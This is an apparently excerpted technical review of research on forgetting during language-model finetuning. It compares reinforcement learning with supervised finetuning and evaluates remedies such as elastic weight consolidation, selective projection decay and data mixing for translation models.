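The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised finetuning, they fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small improvement on the new task came with a large drop in the old scores. In chemistry, using a larger model did not improve the trade-off under supervised finetuning, which was the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

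Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations less than supervised finetuning did. The researchers fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to models with similar accuracy on the new task and checked whether paragraphs that had similar internal vectors in the base model still had similar vectors after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and supervised finetuning 0.56.

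One weakness is the choice of learning rates. For supervised finetuning of the language models, the researchers tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵. Lin and colleagues found that fully finetuned models kept most of their general ability at 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lowest rate tried here. A lower rate might have given supervised finetuning a better trade-off. But reinforcement learning used similar rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, without causing the same damage, so the learning rate alone can't explain the gap.

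### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one they found was the KL divergence between the base model π₀ and the finetuned model π, measured on inputs from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The formula sums over all possible answers y to an input x, then averages over inputs. The value is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. It becomes large if the finetuned model has nearly stopped giving answers that the base model gave often. Swapping the two models changes the value, and in this formula the base model comes first.

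Testing the idea properly took far more training runs than the researchers could afford with language models, so they built a small image experiment. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. For the digits, any number that was even or odd like the one in the picture counted as right, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then finetuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. With about 500 runs per method, they fitted a curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures:

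| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, finetuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Change in internal vectors | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Runs of supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. KL divergence explained less of the variation in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Weight changes were a poor predictor, and Joshi and colleagues likewise could not tell catastrophic runs from harmless ones by how far the weights had moved.

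A developer can measure this divergence during training without testing any old abilities, so the measure would be very useful if it proved reliable. But the curve can't show that a large divergence causes forgetting, since more aggressive training could increase both.

### Why some right answers cause less change

Many tasks have several right answers, and training on different ones can move a model by very different amounts. Suppose a model has to translate "Hello" into German. It repeats the English with probability 0.6, writes "Hallo" with probability 0.3 and writes "Guten Tag" with probability 0.1. Both German answers are right. Here are two finetuned models that never make a mistake:

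| | "Hello" | "Hallo" | "Guten Tag" | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keeps both right answers in proportion | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Gives only the rarer right answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The last column uses the other direction, KL(π‖π₀), with the finetuned model first. For the second row, it is

$$0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.3}+0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.1}=\log 2.5\approx 0.92$$

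and for the third row it is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. With the base model first, both values would be infinite, because the finetuned models give zero probability to an answer that the base model often gave. Real models never reach exactly zero. If the finetuned models had probabilities of (0.05, 0.7125, 0.2375) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), each would be right 95% of the time, and their divergences with the base model first would be 1.14 and 1.81. The model that keeps the proportions is closer to the base model in both directions.

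Reinforcement learning tends to preserve the relative frequencies of the base model's right answers. Suppose we train a model to give greetings in German. Out of ten answers from the base model, we would expect six to be "Hello", three "Hallo" and one "Guten Tag". If training rewards both German greetings equally, it reinforces "Hallo" about three times as often as "Guten Tag", so their ratio stays roughly the same. Supervised finetuning moves the model towards whatever the dataset contains. If every target is "Guten Tag", the model moves towards always answering "Guten Tag".

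Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the always-correct model closest to the base model, as measured by KL(π‖π₀). They call this preference "RL's Razor". Neural networks don't generally satisfy one of the assumptions, which concerns the set of probability distributions the model can represent. So the theorem explains why reinforcement learning might stay close to the base model, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

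If the answers matter more than the training method, supervised finetuning on the right answers should also preserve old abilities. The digit experiment could test this directly because the researchers could calculate the closest always-correct distribution for every image. When they used supervised finetuning on labels drawn from that distribution, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised finetuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off.

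These two tests are the study's best evidence that the supervised loss isn't itself the problem. They don't explain why a large change in the model's answers on one task harms its performance on another, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the mechanism.

### The role of the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised finetuning in at least two ways that could reduce forgetting. The model trains on its own current answers, and training can lower the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task with four methods:

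| | Model's own current answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Uses right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Uses only right answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | Supervised finetuning |

SimPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, while 1–0 REINFORCE ignores the model's wrong answers. At the same accuracy, the two methods in the left column preserved more of the model's other abilities and moved the model less. SimPO behaved much like supervised finetuning, so learning from wrong answers does not explain the difference. DPO also trains on pairs of answers, but it caused much less forgetting than instruction finetuning in the experiments of Thede and colleagues. SimPO lacks DPO's comparison with the original model, which may account for the different results.

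Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 generated the answers for supervised finetuning. For the two largest models, the table shows the gain on the new task followed by the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

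| Model and new task | Supervised finetuning: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

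GRPO also improved instruction following less than supervised finetuning did, so part of its advantage there could come from weaker training. That can't explain the puzzle results, where GRPO improved performance more than twice as much as supervised finetuning and caused no forgetting on average. GRPO training on the puzzles also preserved the model's ability in ordinary conversation. On a chat benchmark, Llama's answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons before training, 0.0% after supervised finetuning on the puzzles, and 42.0% after GRPO.

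Chen and colleagues' version of GRPO penalized the model for moving away from the base model, but removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare each answer with the rest of its group. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO on most tasks, but they forgot much less than those trained with supervised finetuning. The most likely cause of the reduced forgetting was therefore training on the model's own answers.

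Generating new answers at every step is expensive, so the researchers tested how recent the answers need to be:

- Answers generated once, by the model before finetuning, did not prevent severe forgetting, even with the wrong ones removed.
- Answers generated again at the start of each pass through the data led to little or no forgetting and at least about the same accuracy as ordinary supervised finetuning.
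- Answers saved from a reinforcement learning run led to only slightly more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself.

The first result is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. After training on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks. It lost 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after training with GRPO. If RL's Razor is right, the model's own correct answers should be the safest data available, because sampling from the base model and keeping the right answers gives exactly the proportions in the second row of the "Hello" example.

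Training on the model's own old answers seems to have gone wrong by moving the model too far from the base model. The divergence was 39.3, compared with only 4.1 after GRPO. The model may have fitted those particular answers too closely, because the dataset held at most five per question and the model went through it twice at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which is very high for full finetuning. Evidently, overly aggressive training can move a model far from the base model even when the data starts close to it.

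### A weaker link between KL and forgetting

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and KL(π₀‖π) across their models, methods and tasks, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, as RL's Razor predicts, but of the two kinds of supervised finetuning, the one with the larger divergence sometimes caused less forgetting. In the MMLU example, finetuning on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence than the other kind (48.4 versus 39.3) but less forgetting.

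Combining different tasks may have weakened the correlation. In the two smallest models, the divergence reached 1,255 on the puzzles but never exceeded 48.4 on MMLU, even though the losses on other tasks were similar in size. A developer might therefore use KL divergence to compare training runs on one task, but a fixed limit for all tasks would make little sense.

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less. Supervised finetuning minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer that is likely under the target distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model‖target), which mainly penalises a model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target. By the usual reasoning, supervised finetuning should preserve old behaviour better.

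One simulation of forgetting used bell curves, with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model itself had only one peak, the supervised objective preserved slightly more, consistent with the usual reasoning. By the time the model had gained 0.9 of overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement learning objective. When the model had two peaks, it lost 0.12 under the supervised objective and almost nothing under the reinforcement learning objective, which could move the second peak to the new task without disturbing the first.

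Language models can already do many different things, so the second case is probably closer to reality. But in the simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was farther away. This suggests that it may protect less against forgetting when the new task is unlike anything the model can already do.

### Is the learning rate more important?

Comparing supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning changes several things at once, including who writes the answers, how much feedback the model gets and which loss it minimises. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tried to isolate the first of these through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so it can provide the same kind of feedback on any text:

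$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\text{student},\text{teacher}\mid x,y_{<t}\big)\right]$$

Here ρ is whichever model writes the text y, and D is a KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities. RL's Razor instead uses KL to compare a model with an earlier version of itself.

The researchers separately varied whether the student or the teacher generated the text, the direction of D, and the learning rate. In the main experiments, they used Llama teachers with 8 billion weights to train students with 1 billion weights on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They fully finetuned each student for 150 updates and repeated each setting three times.

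The learning rate had by far the largest effect on forgetting. The average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a rate of 10⁻⁵, regardless of who wrote the training text, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. When the researchers tried more rates on the arithmetic task, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than the student's own text in nearly every comparison, which is the opposite of what the on-policy explanation predicts.

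Students could learn the new tasks about as well at the lower rate. With KL(teacher‖student), they averaged 71% to 73% at both rates, with either source of text. With KL(student‖teacher), results ranged from 35% to 72%.

This agrees with what Lin and colleagues found for ordinary supervised finetuning. But when Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the finetuned model forgot less but could not match the higher rate's accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. Distillation may learn faster at low rates because the teacher gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position, while an ordinary dataset gives only one correct token.

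The learning rate may also explain why reinforcement learning seemed to change only a few of a model's weights, a claimed reason that it protects models. In the distillation experiments, 85% to 90% of the weights barely changed at the lower rate, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher one, and the source of the text made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues found another cause in their own models, whose weights they had stored in a 16-bit format that rounds very small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer concentrated in a few weights.

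Training on the student's own text did have some benefits. Students trained this way on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers scored 10% to 15% higher on harder puzzles with four. In another test, the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own text with KL(student‖teacher) mostly kept answering in English, while the others switched almost completely to Spanish. This could matter for translation models, which often produce output in the wrong language after finetuning.

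Piskorz and colleagues did not compare supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning directly. Their students had at most 1.5 billion weights, and most of the text was short, with teachers' answers averaging 94 to 135 tokens in the main tasks. The results therefore don't refute the finding that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they make it much harder to attribute the difference to on-policy data alone. RL's Razor could still be partly right, since a lower learning rate should also keep a model closer to its base.

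### Answers that the model can't reproduce

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that supervised finetuning causes problems mainly when the training answers come from an expert the student can't imitate. They call an expert "realizable" if some setting of the student's weights would reproduce its behaviour exactly.

A simple way to get a realizable expert is to train a copy of the student with reinforcement learning. The researchers did this with a 3-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics. They then trained the original student on the expert's answers with supervised finetuning. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger and stronger model.

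Supervised finetuning on the realizable expert's answers matched the expert's accuracy and lowered the student's MMLU score by at most 0.5 points. Distillation on the student's own text did no better. Finetuning on DeepSeek's answers lowered the MMLU score by more than 2 points, and the student remained much less accurate than its teacher in mathematics.

This experiment found that supervised finetuning does little damage when the answers come from a version of the same kind of model trained with reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had found the same on other tasks. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that the answers matter more than the training algorithm.

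These results are weaker evidence that realizability is the reason. DeepSeek's solutions probably also differ in style and length from what the student would write, and the student might be able to reproduce many of them while assigning them very low probability. The answers in Chen and colleagues' first test came from the student, so they were realizable by definition, but training on them still caused severe forgetting. The difference in MMLU scores is also small, and MMLU is only one benchmark.

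The study's mathematical results concern how well the student learns the task. In the hardest case, nearly all of the expert's demonstrations give a right answer that the student can't produce. If only one in 100 gives a right answer that it can produce, the student needs roughly 100 times as many demonstrations. It can avoid this by generating its own answers and getting the probability that the expert would give each one.

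Self-distillation uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that has a worked solution in its prompt and a student that doesn't. The student generates an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities on that text towards the teacher's. In a 2026 follow-up to RL's Razor, Shenfeld and co-authors argued that this reduces forgetting when finetuning on tasks that have example solutions but no automatic way to score answers, as with much translation data. The teacher should stay close to the student because they are the same model. The results of Piskorz and colleagues suggest that a fair test would also use a low learning rate for ordinary supervised finetuning.

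### Translation into unfamiliar languages

The most relevant comparison for translation comes from *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* by Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (June 2026). They fully finetuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 and a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on about 23,600 sentence pairs. Some pairs were for translating four varieties of Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland, into German, and the rest were for translating between English and seven other languages with very little data.

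Each prompt included reference material: dictionary entries for the words in the sentence, a few translated examples and, where available, passages from a grammar book. For reinforcement learning, the reward was the translation's chrF score, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with a human translation. The researchers then tested the models on two other Romansh varieties and on translation from English into five unrelated languages: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The table gives chrF scores, which range from 0 to 100. The last column shows scores on the unrelated languages without the reference material.

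| Model | Trained Romansh | Other Romansh | Unrelated languages | Unrelated, no reference material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 34.1 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Supervised finetuning | 60.2 | 54.6 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 30.1 | 28.6 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| Supervised finetuning | 55.8 | 49.7 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.7 | 44.1 | 23.9 | 11.6 |

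Supervised finetuning was clearly better than reinforcement learning on the trained Romansh varieties and their close relatives. On the unrelated languages, supervised finetuning scored below the base model on average, while reinforcement learning scored above it. The exception was Kalamang, where supervised finetuning also beat the base model, by 3.0 points with Qwen and 4.3 with Llama.

The last column suggests that the supervised Qwen model lost much of its ability to use a dictionary and examples in the prompt, rather than what little it knew of the languages. Without this reference material, it did about as well as the base model. Adding the material raised the base model's score by 4.9 points but lowered the supervised model's by 4.4. In 2024, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a similar loss of few-shot ability after full finetuning.

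Reinforcement learning made the models better at using the same material. One Kalamang sentence meant "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." The model trained with reinforcement learning translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", while the supervised model wrote "Rustam wants to wash his hands." Qwen's score from English into Kalamang fell by 8.4 points when the researchers left the dictionary out of both training and testing, by 7.3 when they left out the example sentences, and by only 1.5 when they left out the grammar passages.

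These results support using reinforcement learning to train models to translate unfamiliar languages with a dictionary. They don't show that it generally preserves a model's ability in languages it already translates well, because the base models translated all five unrelated languages poorly. Without the reference material, Qwen also scored slightly lower after reinforcement learning than its base model did.

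Supervised finetuning also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate for reinforcement learning, which is a serious confound given the distillation results. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before the translation, but supervised finetuning trained the model to reproduce only the reference translation. Reinforcement learning scored only the final translation, so the model was free to reason first. Some of the supervised model's lost ability on other tasks may therefore come from learning to skip the reasoning. A fairer comparison would use several learning rates for both methods and include worked reasoning in the supervised answers.

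### Reinforcement learning with LoRA

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (May 2026) found almost no forgetting of languages left out of the reinforcement learning. It trained NLLB models with 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights to translate from English into 13 other languages. The reward came from two neural networks that judge a translation without a human reference, so training needed only English sentences.

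The researchers credit LoRA's frozen weights for the lack of forgetting. But supervised finetuning, for which they also used LoRA, caused very little forgetting too. So the study can't show whether reinforcement learning, LoRA or the small amount of training protected the other languages. Full finetuning with both methods on the same sentences would help separate these explanations.

The same study shows that reinforcement learning can also ruin a model. In a longer run of 10,000 updates, the Tibetan translation score fell below 2 on chrF++, although the base models had scored above 20. The researchers trace the collapse to the way GRPO calculates the advantage of each translation:

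$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+0.0001}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages similar in size across groups, even when the rewards within a group hardly differ. For two translations with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, the advantages are about 1 and −1. For rewards of 0.801 and 0.800, they are still about 0.83 and −0.83, although the difference is probably noise. Late in training, when all the Tibetan translations received similar rewards, the model was making large updates based on such differences. The researchers avoided the damage by keeping an earlier checkpoint, which they could identify only because they had tested the model throughout the run.

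## Which remedies keep general ability, and what do they miss?

Elastic weight consolidation, which keeps a model's most important weights close to their original values, preserved general ability best in a 2026 comparison of eleven remedies for translation finetuning. It did very little to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions about the translation, such as a request for a formal tone. Adding examples of such instructions to the training data preserved that ability, but only for the kinds of instruction and the wording in the examples.

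COMET scores in this section are on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Early remedies for translation models

*Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning* (Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) used LoRA to finetune LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights on translation between English and five other European languages. The finetuned models translated well from a plain instruction, but adding example translations to the prompt tended to make their output worse. On German legal texts translated into English, the smaller model scored 84.11 COMET with no examples and 82.67 with five. Legal examples should have helped, since they show the model the right vocabulary and style.

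Sometimes the examples ruined a translation. The smaller model correctly translated an English sentence about racist abuse of Chinese people and other Asians into Portuguese without examples, but with them it wrote a Portuguese sentence about school holidays in Turkmenistan. The researchers counted a translation as this kind of failure if it scored above 30 BLEU without examples and below 3 with them. The failure rate was 2.70% on legal texts.

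The remedy was to put a random number of worked examples, from zero to five, in each training prompt. The smaller model then scored 84.26 on the same legal texts with no examples and 84.43 with five, and the failure rate fell to 0.05%. It could also learn terms from the examples again. For instance, it translated the German abbreviation GVO as "GMOs" when given examples, but left it unchanged without them.

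These figures compare each finetuned model with itself, so they show that it stopped benefiting from examples, not that it fell below the base model. On general German→English text, the finetuned model scored 88.53 with five examples and the original LLaMA scored 88.06. The lost benefit from examples also limits Zhang and colleagues' finding that LoRA preserves few-shot ability. Alves and colleagues used a rank of 256, far above Zhang's default of 4, and a larger dataset.

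Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024), in *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, tested a wider range of translation abilities in LLaMA and Falcon models with 7 to 65 billion weights. They finetuned the models on translation between English and German, Russian or Chinese. Overall translation quality rose, but some abilities declined after only 18,000 examples:

- Five examples in the prompt showed the model whether to write formal or informal German. The smallest LLaMA's accuracy on informal German fell from 98.2% to 86.2%.
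- The same model's COMET score on COVID-19 texts from English into Russian, again with five examples, fell from 83.08 to 82.34.
- In passages of about ten sentences, some words could only be translated correctly with the help of an earlier sentence. Falcon's accuracy on these, with 40 billion weights, fell from 91% to 85%.

Finetuning on larger datasets generally did more damage. Idioms were an exception. The largest LLaMA translated them at least as well after finetuning as before, though it had not been very good at them to begin with.

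Stap and colleagues wanted a remedy that didn't need examples of every ability. They finetuned the smallest LLaMA on 89,000 translation pairs mixed with 89,000 paragraphs of ordinary news commentary. With translation pairs alone, accuracy fell by up to 19.8 points on formal German and 11.0 on informal. With the mixture, it fell by 2.5 points and 0.7 points. The model also translated slightly better than one trained on 178,000 translation pairs, so the benefit didn't come from having more examples. The remedy worked less well on documents, where the loss in translating from Russian into English shrank from as much as 7.5 points to 3.5.

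### How the newer remedies work

The models in that experiment had only been pretrained, and the formality test relied on examples in the prompt. Most people now use instruction-tuned models and ask for what they want without giving examples. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, tested eleven remedies in this setting. The remedies constrain the model with additional data, a model's outputs or the base model's weights.

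Data mixing adds general examples to the finetuning data. If a share p of the examples is general, the average loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}=(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}$$

so training now has a reason to preserve general ability. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that a share of 1% was enough to keep the loss on pretraining text from rising much. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, and fitted this formula for the loss on pretraining text after finetuning:

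$$L_{\text{after}}=L_{\text{before}}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

D is the number of finetuning tokens and N is the number of weights. The other constants depend on the finetuning text. For scientific papers, B was 544 and α was 0.74, so mixing in 1% of pretraining text divides the middle term by 6.44^0.74, or about 4. For Wikipedia, which is more similar to the pretraining text, the same 1% divides the term by only about 2. But Bethune and colleagues measured only this loss, and a model can predict ordinary text as well as before while following instructions worse.

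Few developers have the pretraining data of the model they are finetuning. Scholz and colleagues therefore used Tülu 3, an open collection of instructions and answers, as their general data.

Model merging trains two models separately, one on translation and one on general data, and averages their weights:

$$W=a\,W_{\text{translation}}+(1-a)\,W_{\text{general}}$$

It resembles the interpolation that Huang and colleagues tried, except that the second model here has had further training of its own.

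Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value before finetuning, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the model's predictions on the old data depend on that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly when F_i is larger. If λ is 1 and a weight moves by 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 when F_i = 10 and 0.0005 when F_i = 0.1.

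The penalty for changing a weight has to vary from weight to weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a small network on several versions of a digit recognition task in turn. When they penalized changes to all weights equally, the network couldn't learn the later versions properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which gives larger penalties to weights that matter more for earlier tasks, it learned the later versions and still performed well on the earlier ones.

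A KL penalty adds λ times the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a frozen copy of the base model to the loss. Scholz and colleagues calculated this penalty on the translation examples. Three other methods change how much particular tokens count in the loss. One ignores the target tokens to which the base model assigns the lowest probability.

Selective projection decay, or SPD, pulls weights back towards the base model only some of the time. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, designed it because a constant pull on every layer was either too strong for the model to learn or too weak to protect it. At each step, SPD calculates the following for each group of weights:

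$$c=-g^{\top}(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_0)$$

The vector g is the gradient, so −g is the direction that currently lowers the loss. The difference θ_{t−1} − θ_0 is how far the weights have moved from the base model. If c is positive, the current direction broadly agrees with the movement so far, and SPD doesn't interfere. If c is negative, the two conflict, and SPD moves the newly updated weights θ̃ part of the way back:

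$$\theta_t=\tilde\theta-\lambda r(\tilde\theta-\theta_0)$$

The ratio r is the increase in distance from the base model in that step, divided by the new distance. If an update increases the distance from 1.00 to 1.02, SPD with λ = 1 returns it to 1.00. With λ = 5, the value Scholz and colleagues used for their larger model, SPD reduces it to 0.92.

The remaining methods were LoRA, freezing the lowest layers, and a variant of EWC that calculates the importance of weights differently.

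### General ability after translation training

In the first stage, Scholz and colleagues finetuned the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 Instruct to translate Amharic, Arabic or Spanish into English, using about a million sentence pairs. They also tested it on German-to-English translation, which was not in the training data, and on eight general benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, reading and instruction following. The table shows results after Amharic training, with the best setting they found for each method.

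| Method | Amharic→English, COMET | German→English, COMET | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.6 | 82.9 | 44.9 |
| Standard finetuning | 71.5 | 83.6 | 38.6 |
| Data mixing | 69.1 | 85.7 | 40.7 |
| Model merging | 70.5 | 84.2 | 41.8 |
| EWC | 70.9 | 83.9 | 42.4 |
| KL penalty | 71.2 | 83.6 | 39.7 |
| SPD | 71.3 | 83.9 | 40.5 |
| LoRA | 67.2 | 83.9 | 39.6 |

Standard finetuning slightly improved German→English and lowered the general score by 6.3 points. Training on Arabic and Spanish also slightly improved German→English, and lowered the general score by 8.1 and 7.0 points respectively. This fits the expectation that related tasks suffer less, but German→English is an easy test because its target language is the same as in training.

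EWC limited the drop on the general benchmarks to 2.5 points after Amharic training and to less than 1 point after Arabic or Spanish training. For almost every setting of another method, some setting of EWC scored higher on both translation and the general benchmarks, so the smaller drop wasn't simply due to EWC learning less.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 Instruct on a million examples of translation between English and either Spanish or Arabic. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method except LoRA. Full finetuning at that rate had done little damage in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but here it lowered the general average from 66.8 to 55.8 after Spanish training. A low learning rate alone is evidently not enough to protect general ability when training is this long.

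The second stage also tested whether the model still followed instructions about how to translate:

- For formality, the prompt asked for a formal or informal translation.
- For grammatical gender, it asked the model to make a person in the text male or female, contrary to the source sentence.
- For length, it asked for a translation longer or shorter than the source. The researchers checked whether the instruction changed the length of the translation in the right direction.

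The last column below averages the three tests.

| Method, after Spanish training | Translation, COMET | General average | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Standard finetuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| KL penalty | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| Model merging | 87.0 | 61.5 | 36.8 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| SPD | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
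| Mixing in all the general data | 86.9 | 60.0 | 34.5 |
| Mixing in 800 general and 1,600 control examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with differently worded prompts | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

EWC again kept the most general ability, losing 1.7 points, but the EWC model followed translation instructions hardly better than the model from standard finetuning. When asked for a formal Spanish translation of a sentence containing "with you", the base model wrote "con usted", while the EWC and standard finetuning models both wrote the informal "contigo".

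The general averages depend heavily on one benchmark, DROP, which consists of questions about short passages. The base model scored 61.5 on it, and the finetuned models scored from about 25 to 66. Without DROP, SPD's average rises to 64.9, almost level with EWC's 65.5, while LoRA's falls to 60.6, only 2.0 points above standard finetuning. After Arabic training, however, SPD scored only 39.7 on translation instructions, compared with 66.8 for the base model and 28.9 for standard finetuning.

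Three of the remedies scored below standard finetuning's average of 55.8 on general ability after Spanish training. Freezing the lowest four layers gave 54.3, even though freezing low layers had helped in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people. Ignoring the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability gave 53.0 and also made its translations worse. Ignoring only the tokens where the model assigned high probability to a different token gave 55.0, close to standard finetuning, because fewer than one token per batch met that condition on average.

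### What mixing in examples preserves

The "control examples" in the table are translations with instructions about formality or gender. There were only 1,600 of them among a million ordinary ones, which makes the score of 67.0 look like a cheap solution. Broken down by test, it is less impressive:

| After Spanish training | Formality | Gender | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.6 | 51.5 | 75.3 |
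| Standard finetuning | 56.1 | 17.8 | 22.9 |
| EWC | 55.5 | 18.2 | 32.2 |
| SPD | 72.0 | 38.5 | 49.5 |
| Mixing in control examples | 95.1 | 78.4 | 27.5 |

The model lost most of its ability to follow length instructions, which none of the control examples covered. It became better than the base model at controlling gender and formality, which raised the average. Mixing in examples of only one control also improved that control without preserving the others. Training on gender examples raised the gender score to 77.9 but left formality at 53.7, slightly below its score after standard finetuning.

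On the formality test, a model that ignores the instruction should score about 50, because its usual tone will match about half of the requests. Standard finetuning scored 56.1, which is close to that. The score covers only translations with a phrase that the scoring program recognises as formal or informal. In Spanish, that was about half of them, so small differences between methods mean little.

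The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. The test prompts asked for a translation "while maintaining" a formal or informal tone. When the training examples instead asked for the formal or informal "form of address", the formality score fell from 95.5 to 53.8. A similar change to the gender prompts lowered the gender score from 77.9 to 17.5. The model had apparently learned to respond to a particular sentence in the prompt, which is of little use to someone who phrases the request in their own words.

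Arabic training with differently worded prompts was the one partial exception. The model then scored 37.3 on gender in German, compared with 8.5 after standard finetuning. Each experiment used only one wording per control in training, so a wide variety of wordings might work better, a question Scholz and colleagues leave open.

Adding more general data was no substitute. The full Tülu collection, with about 909,000 examples, nearly doubled the dataset and raised training time from 16.9 to 53.5 hours on the same number of processors. The general average still fell to 60.0, and the score on translation instructions fell to 34.5. Almost half of the training examples in this run were general, so Bethune's 1% rule doesn't hold for every ability or every kind of general data.

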